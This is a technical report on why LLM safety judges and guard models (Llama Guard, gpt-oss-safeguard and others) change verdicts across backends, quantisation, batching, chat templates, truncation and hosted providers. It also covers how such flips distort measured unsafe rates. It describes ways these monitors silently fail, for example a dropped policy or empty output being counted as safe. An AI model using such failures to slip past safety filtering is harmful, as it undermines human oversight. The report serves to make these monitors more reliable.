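Backends can still differ after their defaults are corrected. Pape and colleagues switched off several optimisations one at a time and found that each could change some answers, with no consistent gain or loss in accuracy.

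Prefix caching stores the results computed for the opening of a prompt and reuses them for later requests with the same opening. The backend then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. Turning caching off changed GSM8K accuracy by at most 1.1 points, but it raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score on Ollama by 3.54 points, a net gain of seven correct answers. Prefix caching suits judges because every request begins with the same policy or list of categories.

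CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the backend replays to save time. Turning them off often left GPQA accuracy unchanged, and otherwise changed it by at most 1.52 points, or three questions. Some individual answers changed even when accuracy did not.

Backends also break ties differently. When two tokens have the same FP16 logit, PyTorch, the library under Transformers, always picks the one with the lower ID. LMDeploy uses a parallel search whose outcome depends on timing. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points but barely affected most other results. If a guard's "safe" and "unsafe" logits were exactly equal, PyTorch would always return the same label, while LMDeploy might not.

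llama.cpp and Ollama keep intermediate sums in FP32, so their results are rounded differently from those of a calculation done entirely in FP16. Pape and colleagues compared the backends layer by layer and found that small errors accumulated until the highest-scoring token changed, with no single layer responsible. The number of requests processed together and the type of GPU can also add differences.

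### Two kernels for the same INT8 model

A backend may contain several kernels for the same multiplication and choose one when it loads the model. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) tested whether that choice matters by switching between two kernels, CUTLASS and Triton, while keeping the GPU, weight file, prompts and vLLM version the same. The test used general-purpose Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and their weights and activations were in INT8.

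In the largest run, the kernels produced different text for all 64 prompts. In a smaller test, each kernel reproduced its own output exactly after a restart, so the differences weren't random variation between runs.

The kernels can round differently when they multiply each sum of products by one scale for the activations and another for the weights. With only two significant digits, for example, (18 × 0.13) × 0.19 gives 0.44, while 18 × (0.13 × 0.19) gives 0.45. The sums themselves can't explain the difference, because integer addition gives the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits, and Chen checked that it did.

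Given identical inputs, the two kernels' outputs never differed by more than one BF16 step at any layer, and only about five values in a million differed at all. Chen changed every weight scale to the nearest power of two, so that multiplying by it adds no rounding error in the normal range. After this change, the two kernels produced identical text in all 24 comparisons, which is strong evidence that scaling caused the original difference. Chen didn't test how the new scales affect the model's accuracy.

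Chen gave both kernels the same text and compared the token each chose at every position, so that one changed token could not affect the next. The kernels chose different tokens at 4.7% of positions. This rose to 34% in the tenth of positions with the smallest margins, and no choices differed above a margin of about 9. The margin predicted changes with an AUROC of 0.94, which is consistent with the explanation that quantisation flips depend on the margin.

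The passages came from Wikipedia, where several next words are often almost equally likely. A guard choosing between two labels should therefore change its answer less than 4.7% of the time. A reasoning judge that writes hundreds of tokens would almost certainly produce different reasoning under the two kernels, but Chen didn't test how often its verdict would change.

FP8 kernels may differ from each other more than INT8 kernels do, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In Chen's comparison of two FP8 implementations, 8% of outputs differed when each output was a sum of 512 products, and 53% differed when each was a sum of 32,768.

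### When the judge receives a different prompt

A guard model depends heavily on its chat template. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reproduces the default template for Llama Guard 2, which contains the task, eleven categories of unsafe content, markers around the conversation, and the instruction to begin with "safe" or "unsafe". If a backend sends only the conversation, without the template, the guard may continue the conversation instead of judging it.

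Prompt handling can change results even when the weights and the software doing the arithmetic are the same. Masoudian and colleagues ran one copy of Llama 3.2 1B directly through Transformers and through LangChain, a library that builds prompts and passes them on. Scores differed by an average of 0.049 on the 0-to-1 scale. For Gemma 3 1B the difference was only 0.002, so a wrapper that barely affects one model's scores may affect another's more.

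An operator can also correct a template and still run the old one. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) warns that LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, reads the template from the tokeniser's configuration file and ignores edits to the separate template file.

Templates for general Llama chat models can also insert a date. The Llama 3.2 template uses the current date if the software provides it and 26 July 2024 otherwise. A Llama chat model acting as a judge may therefore receive different tokens on two backends, or on the same backend on different days. That difference alone could flip the verdict on an item near the decision boundary. The Llama Guard 2 template has no date.

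The reasoning judge gpt-oss-safeguard needs a format called harmony, which separates the policy, the content, the reasoning and the final label. An operator who sends vLLM plain text instead of chat messages has to write out that format. OpenAI says the model uses "medium" reasoning effort by default and that a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high", changes it. If a wrapper replaces the operator's system message and omits that line, the judge returns to medium effort.

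Some wrappers add their own instructions. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page documents a wrapper that instructs the judge to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", whereas OpenAI's example policy requires 0 or 1. An operator who moves that policy to Mozilla.ai's wrapper without editing it would give the judge conflicting instructions about its answer.

### Text that never reaches the judge

A backend may shorten a long prompt without returning an error. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports this happening with AI agents on Ollama. The default context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, was 4,096 tokens. Ollama reserved part of it for the reply, which left about 2,050 tokens for a prompt that typically had about 5,500.

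Ollama cut off roughly two-thirds of each prompt, including the policy the agents had to follow. It logged a warning but returned no error. Each of the three models tested completed at most 1% of its tasks, and 79% of Gemma 4's outputs were malformed. A larger context window eliminated the malformed outputs.

The same default could remove a safety judge's policy while leaving the end of the conversation in place. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, although 400 to 600 seem to work best. Even a short policy could be removed if the conversation is long.

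Researchers also shorten text deliberately. *SafeStart* (2026) gave Llama Guard 3 the first 1,024 tokens of each reply but gave a second judge, the HarmBench classifier, 512. *CourtGuard* (2026) limited one guard, JailJudge-guard, to 1,536 input tokens and also ran it at 4 bits. Such limits save computation, but a reply that starts with a refusal and becomes harmful after 1,100 tokens would look safe to a judge that receives only the first 1,024. Two builds with different limits may give different verdicts because they receive different text.

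### Losing or misreading the verdict

Output limits matter most for reasoning judges. By default, vLLM generates at most 16 new tokens. That is enough for a guard that writes "unsafe" and a category code, but a guard that reasons for about 238 tokens, like the one Na tested, would be cut off in the middle of its reasoning. OpenAI advises operators not to limit gpt-oss-safeguard's output and to lower its reasoning effort instead if they need faster answers.

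The code that reads the output then determines how to treat a missing verdict. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard passes an item if the output is empty. Its wrapper for gpt-oss-safeguard treats an unreadable verdict as a violation and records a parsing failure. If a backend starts cutting off outputs, the first wrapper would miss more harmful items and the second would block more harmless ones. The first wrapper also searches for "unsafe" anywhere in the output, which can produce false alarms because unfinished reasoning may contain the word in a claim that the full output would have rejected.

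Small formatting differences can also have large effects. *SafeStart* counts a reply as unsafe if Llama Guard 3's output starts with "unsafe". Zhang and colleagues found that one of their two guards writes two newlines before its label. If the serving software returns those newlines and the scoring code doesn't remove them, checking whether the output starts with "unsafe" will miss every unsafe item.

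Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they read verdicts directly from the logits. They first read the position immediately after the prompt, where this guard writes a newline rather than a label, and measured a block rate of zero even though the guard blocks almost everything. They now check the total probability of the two labels at the position they read. A total well below 1 is a sign of a formatting problem, whichever label has the higher logit.

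Constrained output, where the backend allows only tokens that fit a specified format such as "safe" or "unsafe", can hide the same kind of failure. For example, a broken template might leave "safe" with a probability of 0.0006, "unsafe" with 0.0004, and ordinary words with the rest. The judge would otherwise write something obviously wrong, but the constraint makes greedy decoding return a normal-looking "safe". A constraint that applies from the first token also prevents a reasoning judge from reasoning.

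*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* reports that constrained output in llama.cpp could also hang indefinitely on prompts longer than 10,000 tokens, with Mistral Large as an example. The paper reports this only for models that use all their weights for every token, not for mixture-of-experts models. A judge that times out returns no verdict, so the wrapper's rule for missing verdicts applies again.

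Some operators ask a judge to return its verdict as a tool call, which is structured output that other software can read. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, tested tool calls with small chat models. By default, vLLM rejected the request, while SGLang accepted it but returned the call as ordinary text, so code that needs a structured verdict would not get one from either server. Both needed extra options at launch to handle tool calls properly.

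### Broken software that looks like a precision effect

A faulty low-precision implementation can make it seem that a judge doesn't work well with fewer bits. Lazem and Teahan (2026) compared 16-bit and quantised versions of eleven language models in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* Each model decided whether to accept or reject information extracted from patient records. The task resembles a judge's because it has two possible verdicts, but none of the models was a safety judge.

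Rounding the weights to 8 bits and running them in BF16 had little effect. The rounded and unrounded versions agreed on 97.8% to 99.5% of the test decisions that passed the researchers' confidence check, and at least 99.8% of all decisions passed. But LLM.int8(), a memory-saving 8-bit method in the bitsandbytes library, made Llama-3-70B and Med42-70B produce unusable text.

Lazem and Teahan attribute the failure to LLM.int8() converting activations from BF16 to FP16. The conversion probably caused overflow. The largest number FP16 can represent is 65,504, far below BF16's limit, so an activation of 100,000 becomes infinity. Subtracting one infinity from another gives "not a number", which can spread through the remaining layers to every logit. The same method worked for the other nine models, including three more 70-billion-weight models from the Llama family. Success on one model is therefore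 weak evidence that the method will work on a similar one.

If a safety judge failed in this way, a wrapper that treats unreadable output as safe would report far fewer unsafe items. An operator who looked only at that count might conclude that 8-bit precision had made the judge more lenient. Reading a few raw outputs would show that the judge's output had become unreadable.

Other failures are harder to notice. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* describes one in mlx_lm, which runs language models on Apple computers. An installation under an old version of Python used incomplete code for newer models and gave wrong results without an error message. The pattern of flips can help identify such faults. Ordinary rounding mostly changes verdicts with small margins, so if many verdicts with wide margins flip, that is a reason to suspect the template, the settings or the software before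 the number format.

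## Why can repeated calls to the same judge disagree?

Repeated calls can disagree even at temperature zero because a server groups each request with others that arrive at the same time. The size of the group affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and a different order can change which label scores higher when two are nearly tied. A hosted judge's verdicts may also differ between calls because the provider has moved the model to different hardware or lowered its precision without changing the model's name.

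### What temperature zero removes

Temperature is a number T by which the software divides the logits before turning them into probabilities. For a judge with two labels and a margin m, the label with the higher logit has the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)).

With m = 0.5, this probability is 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.993 at T = 0.1. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) removes the random draw, but the logits can still vary between calls.

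Random sampling can cause a lot of disagreement between repeated calls. *The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 tasks. Each model chose the better of two replies 50 times per task. Its preference flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time on 28% of the tasks. Deterministic decoding reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. The judges in this test compared general quality, not safety.

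Some researchers use a temperature slightly above zero. *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) tested two general chat models as judges at a temperature of 0.01 with ten random seeds. Consistency (maximum 1) was 0.94 to 1.00 when the judge answered directly and 0.83 to 0.99 when it reasoned first. Reasoning lowered consistency in all 12 comparisons. At this temperature, a logit margin of 0.05 over the next token gives the leading token a probability of 99.3%, so random sampling matters only when the top tokens are nearly tied. Such near-ties are more likely to occur somewhere in the output when a judge writes hundreds of tokens.

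### How other people's requests change a verdict

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), explains the main cause of the remaining variation. When a chip generates a token, reading the judge's weights from memory usually takes longer than multiplying by them. Servers therefore process requests in batches, so that they can read the weights once for the whole batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.

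The batch size affects how a kernel divides its work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). With one request, there are few sums to compute, and giving each to a single processing unit would leave much of the chip idle. The kernel might therefore split a sum of 4,096 products among eight units, each adding 512, and then combine the eight partial sums. With 64 requests, there are enough sums to keep every unit busy, so one unit might add all 4,096 products in a sum in sequence. The two methods round at different points, which can change the logits slightly.

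Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example of the effect of such a change in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*. In one run, a model gave the next token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two tokens' logits had shrunk from 0.125 to almost zero. For logits between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so a change in the last bit of one logit could explain why the model chose a different token.

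The kernels give the same result whenever the batch is the same, but the batch varies. Servers that use CPUs or Google's TPU chips have the same problem. A common explanation instead blames parallel processing, in which processing units finish in an unpredictable order and each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready, an operation called an atomic add. However, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Horace He argues that a pass through a language model usually contains no atomic adds.

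*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides good evidence for He's account. Kadadekar retested 55 cases in which the label of a small chat model's reply had changed with the batch in earlier runs. On standard vLLM, 22 of the labels flipped again. With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, no labels flipped and none of the replies changed. The result applies to three models on vLLM 0.19.1 and an H100 GPU, and other backends may have further sources of variation.

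An operator who runs a judge on one server and sends it one item at a time should therefore usually get the same verdict each time they repeat a call. This fits Chen's finding that each INT8 kernel reproduced its own output after a restart.

Restarting the software can still change results if it times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues repeated such a search on one GPU in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The search picked a different version for one of nine matrix shapes because several versions were almost equally fast.

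### Different GPUs

Yuan and colleagues measured how much results vary when both the hardware and the batch size change. They ran four general language models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and a batch size of 8, 16 or 32.

Changing the number or type of GPUs can alter the arithmetic. When several GPUs share a model, each computes part of a sum, and they then combine the parts. Different types of GPU tend to use different kernels, and Cooper and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication circuits also round differently between generations.

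The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition maths problems and MATH500 has 500 maths problems.

| Test and format | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
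| AIME'24, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. That figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve results, so the highest and lowest must differ by at least 17 points. But AIME'24 is a very small test, with each problem worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point.

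Computing in FP32 removed nearly all the variation. FP16 usually helped, but in two of the eight comparisons it was slightly or clearly worse than BF16. An FP32 model can still give the same wrong answer in every configuration.

The two DeepSeek models write long reasoning before they answer, and their replies varied far more in length than those of the other two models. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of reply length was about 9,200 tokens for the DeepSeek models and 119 to 211 tokens for the others. If a reasoning judge varied in this way and the operator limited its output, one server might return a verdict while another cut the judge off before it reached one.

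Cooper and colleagues measured both of the quantities that determine whether a token flips, using three general language models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. Moving from one type of GPU to another in BF16 shifted the margin by a median of 0.063. About 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1, and the density of margins near zero was between 0.06 and 0.17. With a density of 0.1, the earlier formula gives a flip rate of

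0.1 × 0.063 / 2 ≈ 0.3% per token.

A guard that writes 238 tokens, like the one Na tested, then has about a 50% chance of at least one token changing. This estimate is rough, and predictions of this kind were typically 1.5 times the rates Cooper and colleagues measured. A change in the reasoning may also leave the verdict unchanged, as it often did in Na's tests. A guard that writes only a label would have a flip rate below 0.3% if its margins are wider than those of ordinary text.

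### Which probabilities move

A judge's score can change between calls even when its verdict doesn't. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary when a model processes the same question in a batch with different other questions. They tested four language models with 8 to 12 billion weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU and a Huawei chip, at batch sizes from 2 to 16. They compared runs only up to the first token that differed, so the probabilities they compared always followed the same text.

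Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The pattern was similar for all the models and chips. The conversion from logits to probabilities explains most of it. If a judge has two labels and its margin shifts by a small amount d, the probability p of either label changes by about

p × (1 − p) × d.

With d = 0.063, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.016, one of 0.8 by 0.010, and one of 0.99 by 0.0006. Under the formula, the change shrinks gradually as the probability moves from 0.5 towards 0 or 1, but Fu and colleagues found about the same variation anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

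A strict threshold such as 0.99 adds less stability than you might expect from these numbers. Scores near 1 move less, but they are also closer together, so a tiny movement may still push an item across the threshold.

Fu and colleagues suggest that one run may be enough to estimate how much a model's output will vary between runs, because the token probabilities show where the top candidates were almost equally likely. This should work well for a guard that gives its label immediately. For a judge that reasons first, the operator would need the probabilities of all the reasoning tokens as well as the label's.

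### Batching and refusals

Kadadekar also tested whether batching affects safety more than other behaviour. The study varied the batch size for the models being judged, not for a judge, and software labelled most of the replies. The results therefore depend on both the replies and the scoring.

The first experiment ran three chat models, each with 1 to 3 billion weights, using greedy decoding. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that test for bias. The control prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Changing the batch changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the control labels, which suggested that safety behaviour was more than three times as fragile as behaviour on the control prompts.

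Most of this difference came from scoring errors. In a manual review of 63 apparent changes, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as cases where a model had refused both times in different words. Kadadekar estimates that the true rate of safety changes was about 0.16%, close to the rate for the control prompts.

The scoring errors made batching look like a safety problem because they affected the safety prompts more than the control prompts. Many of the control prompts are multiple choice, where a slight rewording of the reply rarely changes which option the software records. Software that detects refusals by looking for particular phrases can record a change from refusing to complying when "I can't help with that" becomes "That isn't something I'll do", even though both are refusals.

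The corrected rate is also uncertain. Only one person reviewed the replies. The review covered only replies whose labels had changed, so it would have missed any case where a model refused in one run and complied in the other but the software gave both replies the same label.

An LLM judge would probably recognise reworded refusals better than phrase matching does. But if researchers batch the judge's requests too, its verdicts may vary, and the researchers could mistake this variation for a change in the judged model. Running the judge several times on the same stored replies would show how often its verdicts vary.

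A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than control labels. They changed 0.94 times as often, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Models whose text changed more often also had more safety label changes, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label can change only if the text does.

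The direction of the changes also differed between experiments. Across the 15 models, 159 replies went from complying to refusing and 81 went the other way. In a separate test of whether the other requests in a batch affect a reply, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe replies. That test would have missed any overall effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. The results don't support a general claim that batching makes models less safe.

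### What determinism costs

The most direct remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which splits each sum the same way whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and RMSNorm (a step that rescales activations) with batch-invariant versions. According to LMSYS, SGLang's deterministic mode, announced in September 2025, builds on this work. vLLM has a VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT setting, which Kadadekar used in version 0.19.1.

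Using the same split for every batch size is slower because the kernel can no longer adapt to the amount of work. Cooper and colleagues give the slowdown for matrix multiplication as about 20%. The slowdown for a whole task can be larger. In an OpenAI developer forum thread that discusses He's article and has the same title, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a user reports that a test took 26 seconds on standard vLLM and 42 seconds with the deterministic kernels, about 60% longer.

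Another system, LLM-42, slows down only the requests that need repeatable output. It generates text with ordinary fast kernels, periodically checks the tokens against a slower deterministic calculation, and rolls back if they differ. A server could use this to make a judge repeatable without slowing down a chatbot it also runs. Neither LLM-42 nor batch-invariant kernels make outputs match across different types of GPU.

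FP32 reduces the effects of batching and GPU differences because its rounding errors are much smaller. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method stores most weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It needs 34% less memory than storing everything in FP32, but it slows down generation because the chip writes each converted matrix to memory and reads it back at twice the width.

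LayerCast makes flips rare but does not eliminate them. On the three GPUs that Cooper and colleagues used, it reduced the median shift in the margin from 0.063 to between 0.00002 and 0.00004. Because the flip rate is proportional to the shift, making the shift ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer.

Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse uses FP32 and also fixes the order of addition. Its kernels depend only on the shape of the matrices, not on the GPU. They use ordinary FP32 instructions that follow a published standard, instead of the chip's specialised matrix circuits, whose rounding NVIDIA doesn't document. In batches of up to 64 requests, a request's result doesn't depend on the other requests.

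The table shows how often the generated text differed. Each range covers four sets of maths and science problems.

| Model | BF16, same GPU type | BF16, different GPU types | LayerCast, different GPU types | ReproFuse, different GPU types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0–25.4% | 88.9–100% | 0–0.51% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.1–17.8% | 30.8–86.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0–20.1% | 70.8–100% | 0–0.51% | 0–0.08% |

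The 0.08% for ReproFuse comes from a single problem, and its final answer didn't change. An H100 attention kernel that ReproFuse does not replace had turned a tiny margin into an exact tie. On a single type of GPU, LayerCast and ReproFuse each produced the same text every time.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. This doesn't show how fast it is relative to ordinary BF16, which can use the fast matrix circuits that ReproFuse avoids.

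Two mistakes can make these remedies appear to fail. The first is leaving TF32 on. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, software may carry out an "FP32" multiplication in this format, which keeps only 10 stored significand bits, unless the operator turns it off. PyTorch's setting does not control kernels written in Triton, which need a separate one. The second is letting the date change between runs, because the Llama 3.2 chat template puts the current date in the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the new date, not the hardware, increased the divergence between different GPUs' outputs by up to 37.6 percentage points.

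For a judge that labels stored replies, the simplest way to get repeatable verdicts is to process the replies one at a time on the same GPU. This is slow but requires no special kernels. A judge that screens live traffic can't avoid changing batches, so it needs batch-invariant kernels or FP32 if its verdicts must be repeatable. Making the verdict on a near tie repeatable doesn't make it more reliable, and a trivial change to the text might still reverse it.

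### Hosted judges

Users of a hosted judge cannot choose its kernels and may not know which build they are using. Some services offer models from many providers under one set of names and send each request to whichever provider is available, so they may switch providers without notice when one is busy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that the providers behind one name can use different quantisation and sampling software.

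Chen and colleagues studied seven judges that assess whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. They took the following steps to keep each judge the same:

1. They specified the provider as well as the model.
2. They turned off automatic switching to other providers.
3. They recorded which provider had answered each request.
4. They discarded answers from any other provider and sent those requests again.

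They also recommend reporting the number of discarded answers and noting when a provider does not disclose its quantisation.

When Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade twice at temperature zero, agreement still ranged from 100% for the most consistent judge to 41.2% for the least. If the researchers' checks worked, switching between providers can't explain the disagreement. But a single provider may use several types of GPU, vary its batch sizes or update its software. When a judge writes out its reasoning before the grade, two runs can also diverge at any token.

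Verdicts were steadier than grades. When Chen and colleagues used a threshold to turn the grades into verdicts, changing only a claim's formatting flipped 2.9% of the verdicts on average. That figure includes any flips that would have occurred between identical calls, so identical calls probably seldom produced different verdicts. The figure may not apply to other thresholds, because Chen and colleagues compared the judges at settings where harmless edits changed few verdicts.

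Yagubyan recommends combining several calls, which is one of the few remedies available to users of a hosted judge. Suppose a judge labels an item unsafe on 80% of calls, independently each time. Two single calls disagree 32% of the time, while two five-call majority votes disagree only 11% of the time. Each vote costs five times as much as a single call. Voting also helps less if the calls are not independent, for example because they all go to the same server at a quiet time and get the same batch size.

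Repeated calls can also reveal an unannounced change to the judge. Fu and colleagues note that earlier work compared outputs to detect when a provider had substituted a cheaper or less precise model. A user can do this by sending a fixed set of test items several times at the start, to measure normal variation, and again at intervals. If the weights are public, the user can also compare the hosted judge with a known build run locally.

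The most useful test items have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because their scores move the most. If the service returns only labels, the user can sample at temperature 1 and compare how often each label appears. For example, if a judge labels an item unsafe on 70% of 200 calls one month and 55% of 200 the next, the difference is about three standard errors. That would be fairly convincing for a single item chosen in advance, but less so if the user checked a hundred items and picked the largest change.

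A switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights should be much easier to detect than a change of GPU. In Khan and Tiwari's tests of Laya, rounding the weights to 4 bits scattered the margins by about twenty times the median shift that Cooper and colleagues found between GPUs. Rounding them to 8 bits scattered the margins by about twice that shift. These figures come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an outside user would struggle to tell a switch to 8-bit weights from a change of GPU.

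This kind of test also can't identify the cause of a large change in scores. A new chat template or a hidden instruction could alter the scores as much as 4-bit weights do. Such a change does show that the judge no longer behaves like the one the user validated, which is enough reason to validate it again or ask the provider what changed.

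## How much can changed verdicts alter the result of a safety evaluation?

Changing about 1% of a judge's verdicts can reverse the ranking of two models if their scores are close and most of the changes go in the same direction. The ranking stays the same when the scores are further apart. Nobody appears to have rerun a published safety evaluation with a quantised copy of its judge, so the evidence comes from arithmetic and from studies that compared different judges.

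### From verdicts to a measured rate

A safety evaluation usually reports the share of a model's replies that the judge labels unsafe. This depends on the true share of unsafe replies, π, and on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity, s, is another name for recall, the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags. Specificity, c, is the share of safe replies that it passes, so 1 − c is its false-alarm rate. Then

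measured rate = π × s + (1 − π) × (1 − c).

Suppose that 5% of model A's replies are unsafe and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. It flags 4.5% of the replies correctly and 1.9% wrongly, so it reports that 6.4% are unsafe. A new build of the judge has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.99. The table shows what each build reports for model A and for a slightly worse model B.

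| Judged model | True rate | Old build reports | New build reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 6.40% | 5.35% |
| B | 6% | 7.28% | 6.22% |

Both builds rank the models correctly. But an evaluator who tested A with the old build and B with the new one would compare 6.40% with 6.22% and wrongly conclude that B is safer.

Judging two models with a single build preserves their order if the build is equally accurate on both models' replies. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured difference between the models is then the true difference multiplied by s + c − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 0.88 for the old build, so a true difference of 1 point is measured as 0.88 points.

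Changing the judge adds two more terms. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, derive them for studies that quantise the judged model, where the judge's accuracy may change because the replies are worded differently. The same algebra covers a new build of the judge:

measured change = J × true change + (change in s) × π − (change in c) × (1 − π),

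where J belongs to the old build and π to the second model. In the example this is 0.88 − 0.12 − 0.94 = −0.18 points. Only the first term comes from the models. The last term is the largest because nearly all the replies are safe, so a 1-point change in specificity affects 94% of them.

As few as 11 changed verdicts can produce this result, since the old build flags 64 of 1,000 replies from model A and the new one flags about 53. The measured rate can't move by more than the flip rate, so flipping 1% of the verdicts moves it by at most 1 percentage point. If model B leads by more than the flip rate on model B's replies, the change of build can't by itself explain the lead.

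Flips in opposite directions have much less effect on the measured rate. Abbas and colleagues ran an 8-bit chat model twice on the same 520 harmful requests, in a different order each time. Reordering the requests changed the batches, which altered the replies enough to change 35 refusal labels. Because 20 changed one way and 15 the other, the refusal rate moved by only about 1 percentage point.

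Small random noise in a judge's margins should also flip roughly as many verdicts in one direction as in the other, because about as many items lie just above the boundary as just below it. Larger noise can also flip verdicts on items further from the boundary. If most replies are safe, more of those items will be on the safe side, so the measured rate of unsafe replies will tend to rise.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

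If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can reverse the formula:

estimated true rate = (measured rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating s and c from a human-labelled sample and applying this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. In the example, the correction gives exactly 5% for model A under either build when it uses that build's own error rates. Applying the old build's error rates to the new build's 5.35% gives 3.8%, so each build needs its own estimates.

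The correction matters most when unsafe replies are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to decide whether two peer reviews made the same criticism. For a safety judge with the same sensitivity and specificity, a measured unsafe rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 2.1%, while a measured rate of 20% would need almost no correction.

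The correction can also fail. It becomes unstable when J is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Too few human labels cause similar problems. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate relied on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that no correction can recover the true rate if the judge flags nothing.

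### Misses and false alarms have different costs

Two builds can make the same number of errors and still not be equally useful to an operator. When a live filter misses an unsafe message, harmful content reaches someone. A false alarm blocks a legitimate message or gives a human reviewer unnecessary work. In an evaluation, misses make a model look safer than it is, and false alarms make it look less safe.

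Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared six general chat models and four guard models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. General models made very different kinds of error. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Hu combines the two error rates into one cost,

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss,

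where FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the share of harmful items that the judge passes, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The table applies this formula to Hu's results for the guard models.

| Guard model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost: half harmful, λ = 1 | Cost: 5% harmful, λ = 1 | Cost: 5% harmful, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.197 | 0.063 | 0.218 |
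| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.179 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.270 | 0.061 | 0.287 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.177 | 0.186 | 0.261 |

WildGuard has the lowest weighted error when half the items are harmful, as in Hu's test set. When 5% are harmful and misses and false alarms count equally, ShieldGemma has the lowest weighted error, although it misses half the harmful items. WildGuard is best again if a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. WildGuard and Aegis may have an advantage in this comparison because their training data overlapped with two of the benchmarks.

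Weighting misses and false alarms equally is unrealistic when harmful content is rare. At 5% harmful content and λ = 1, a filter that never flags anything has a cost of 0.05, lower than that of any of the four guards. An operator who runs a guard must therefore consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

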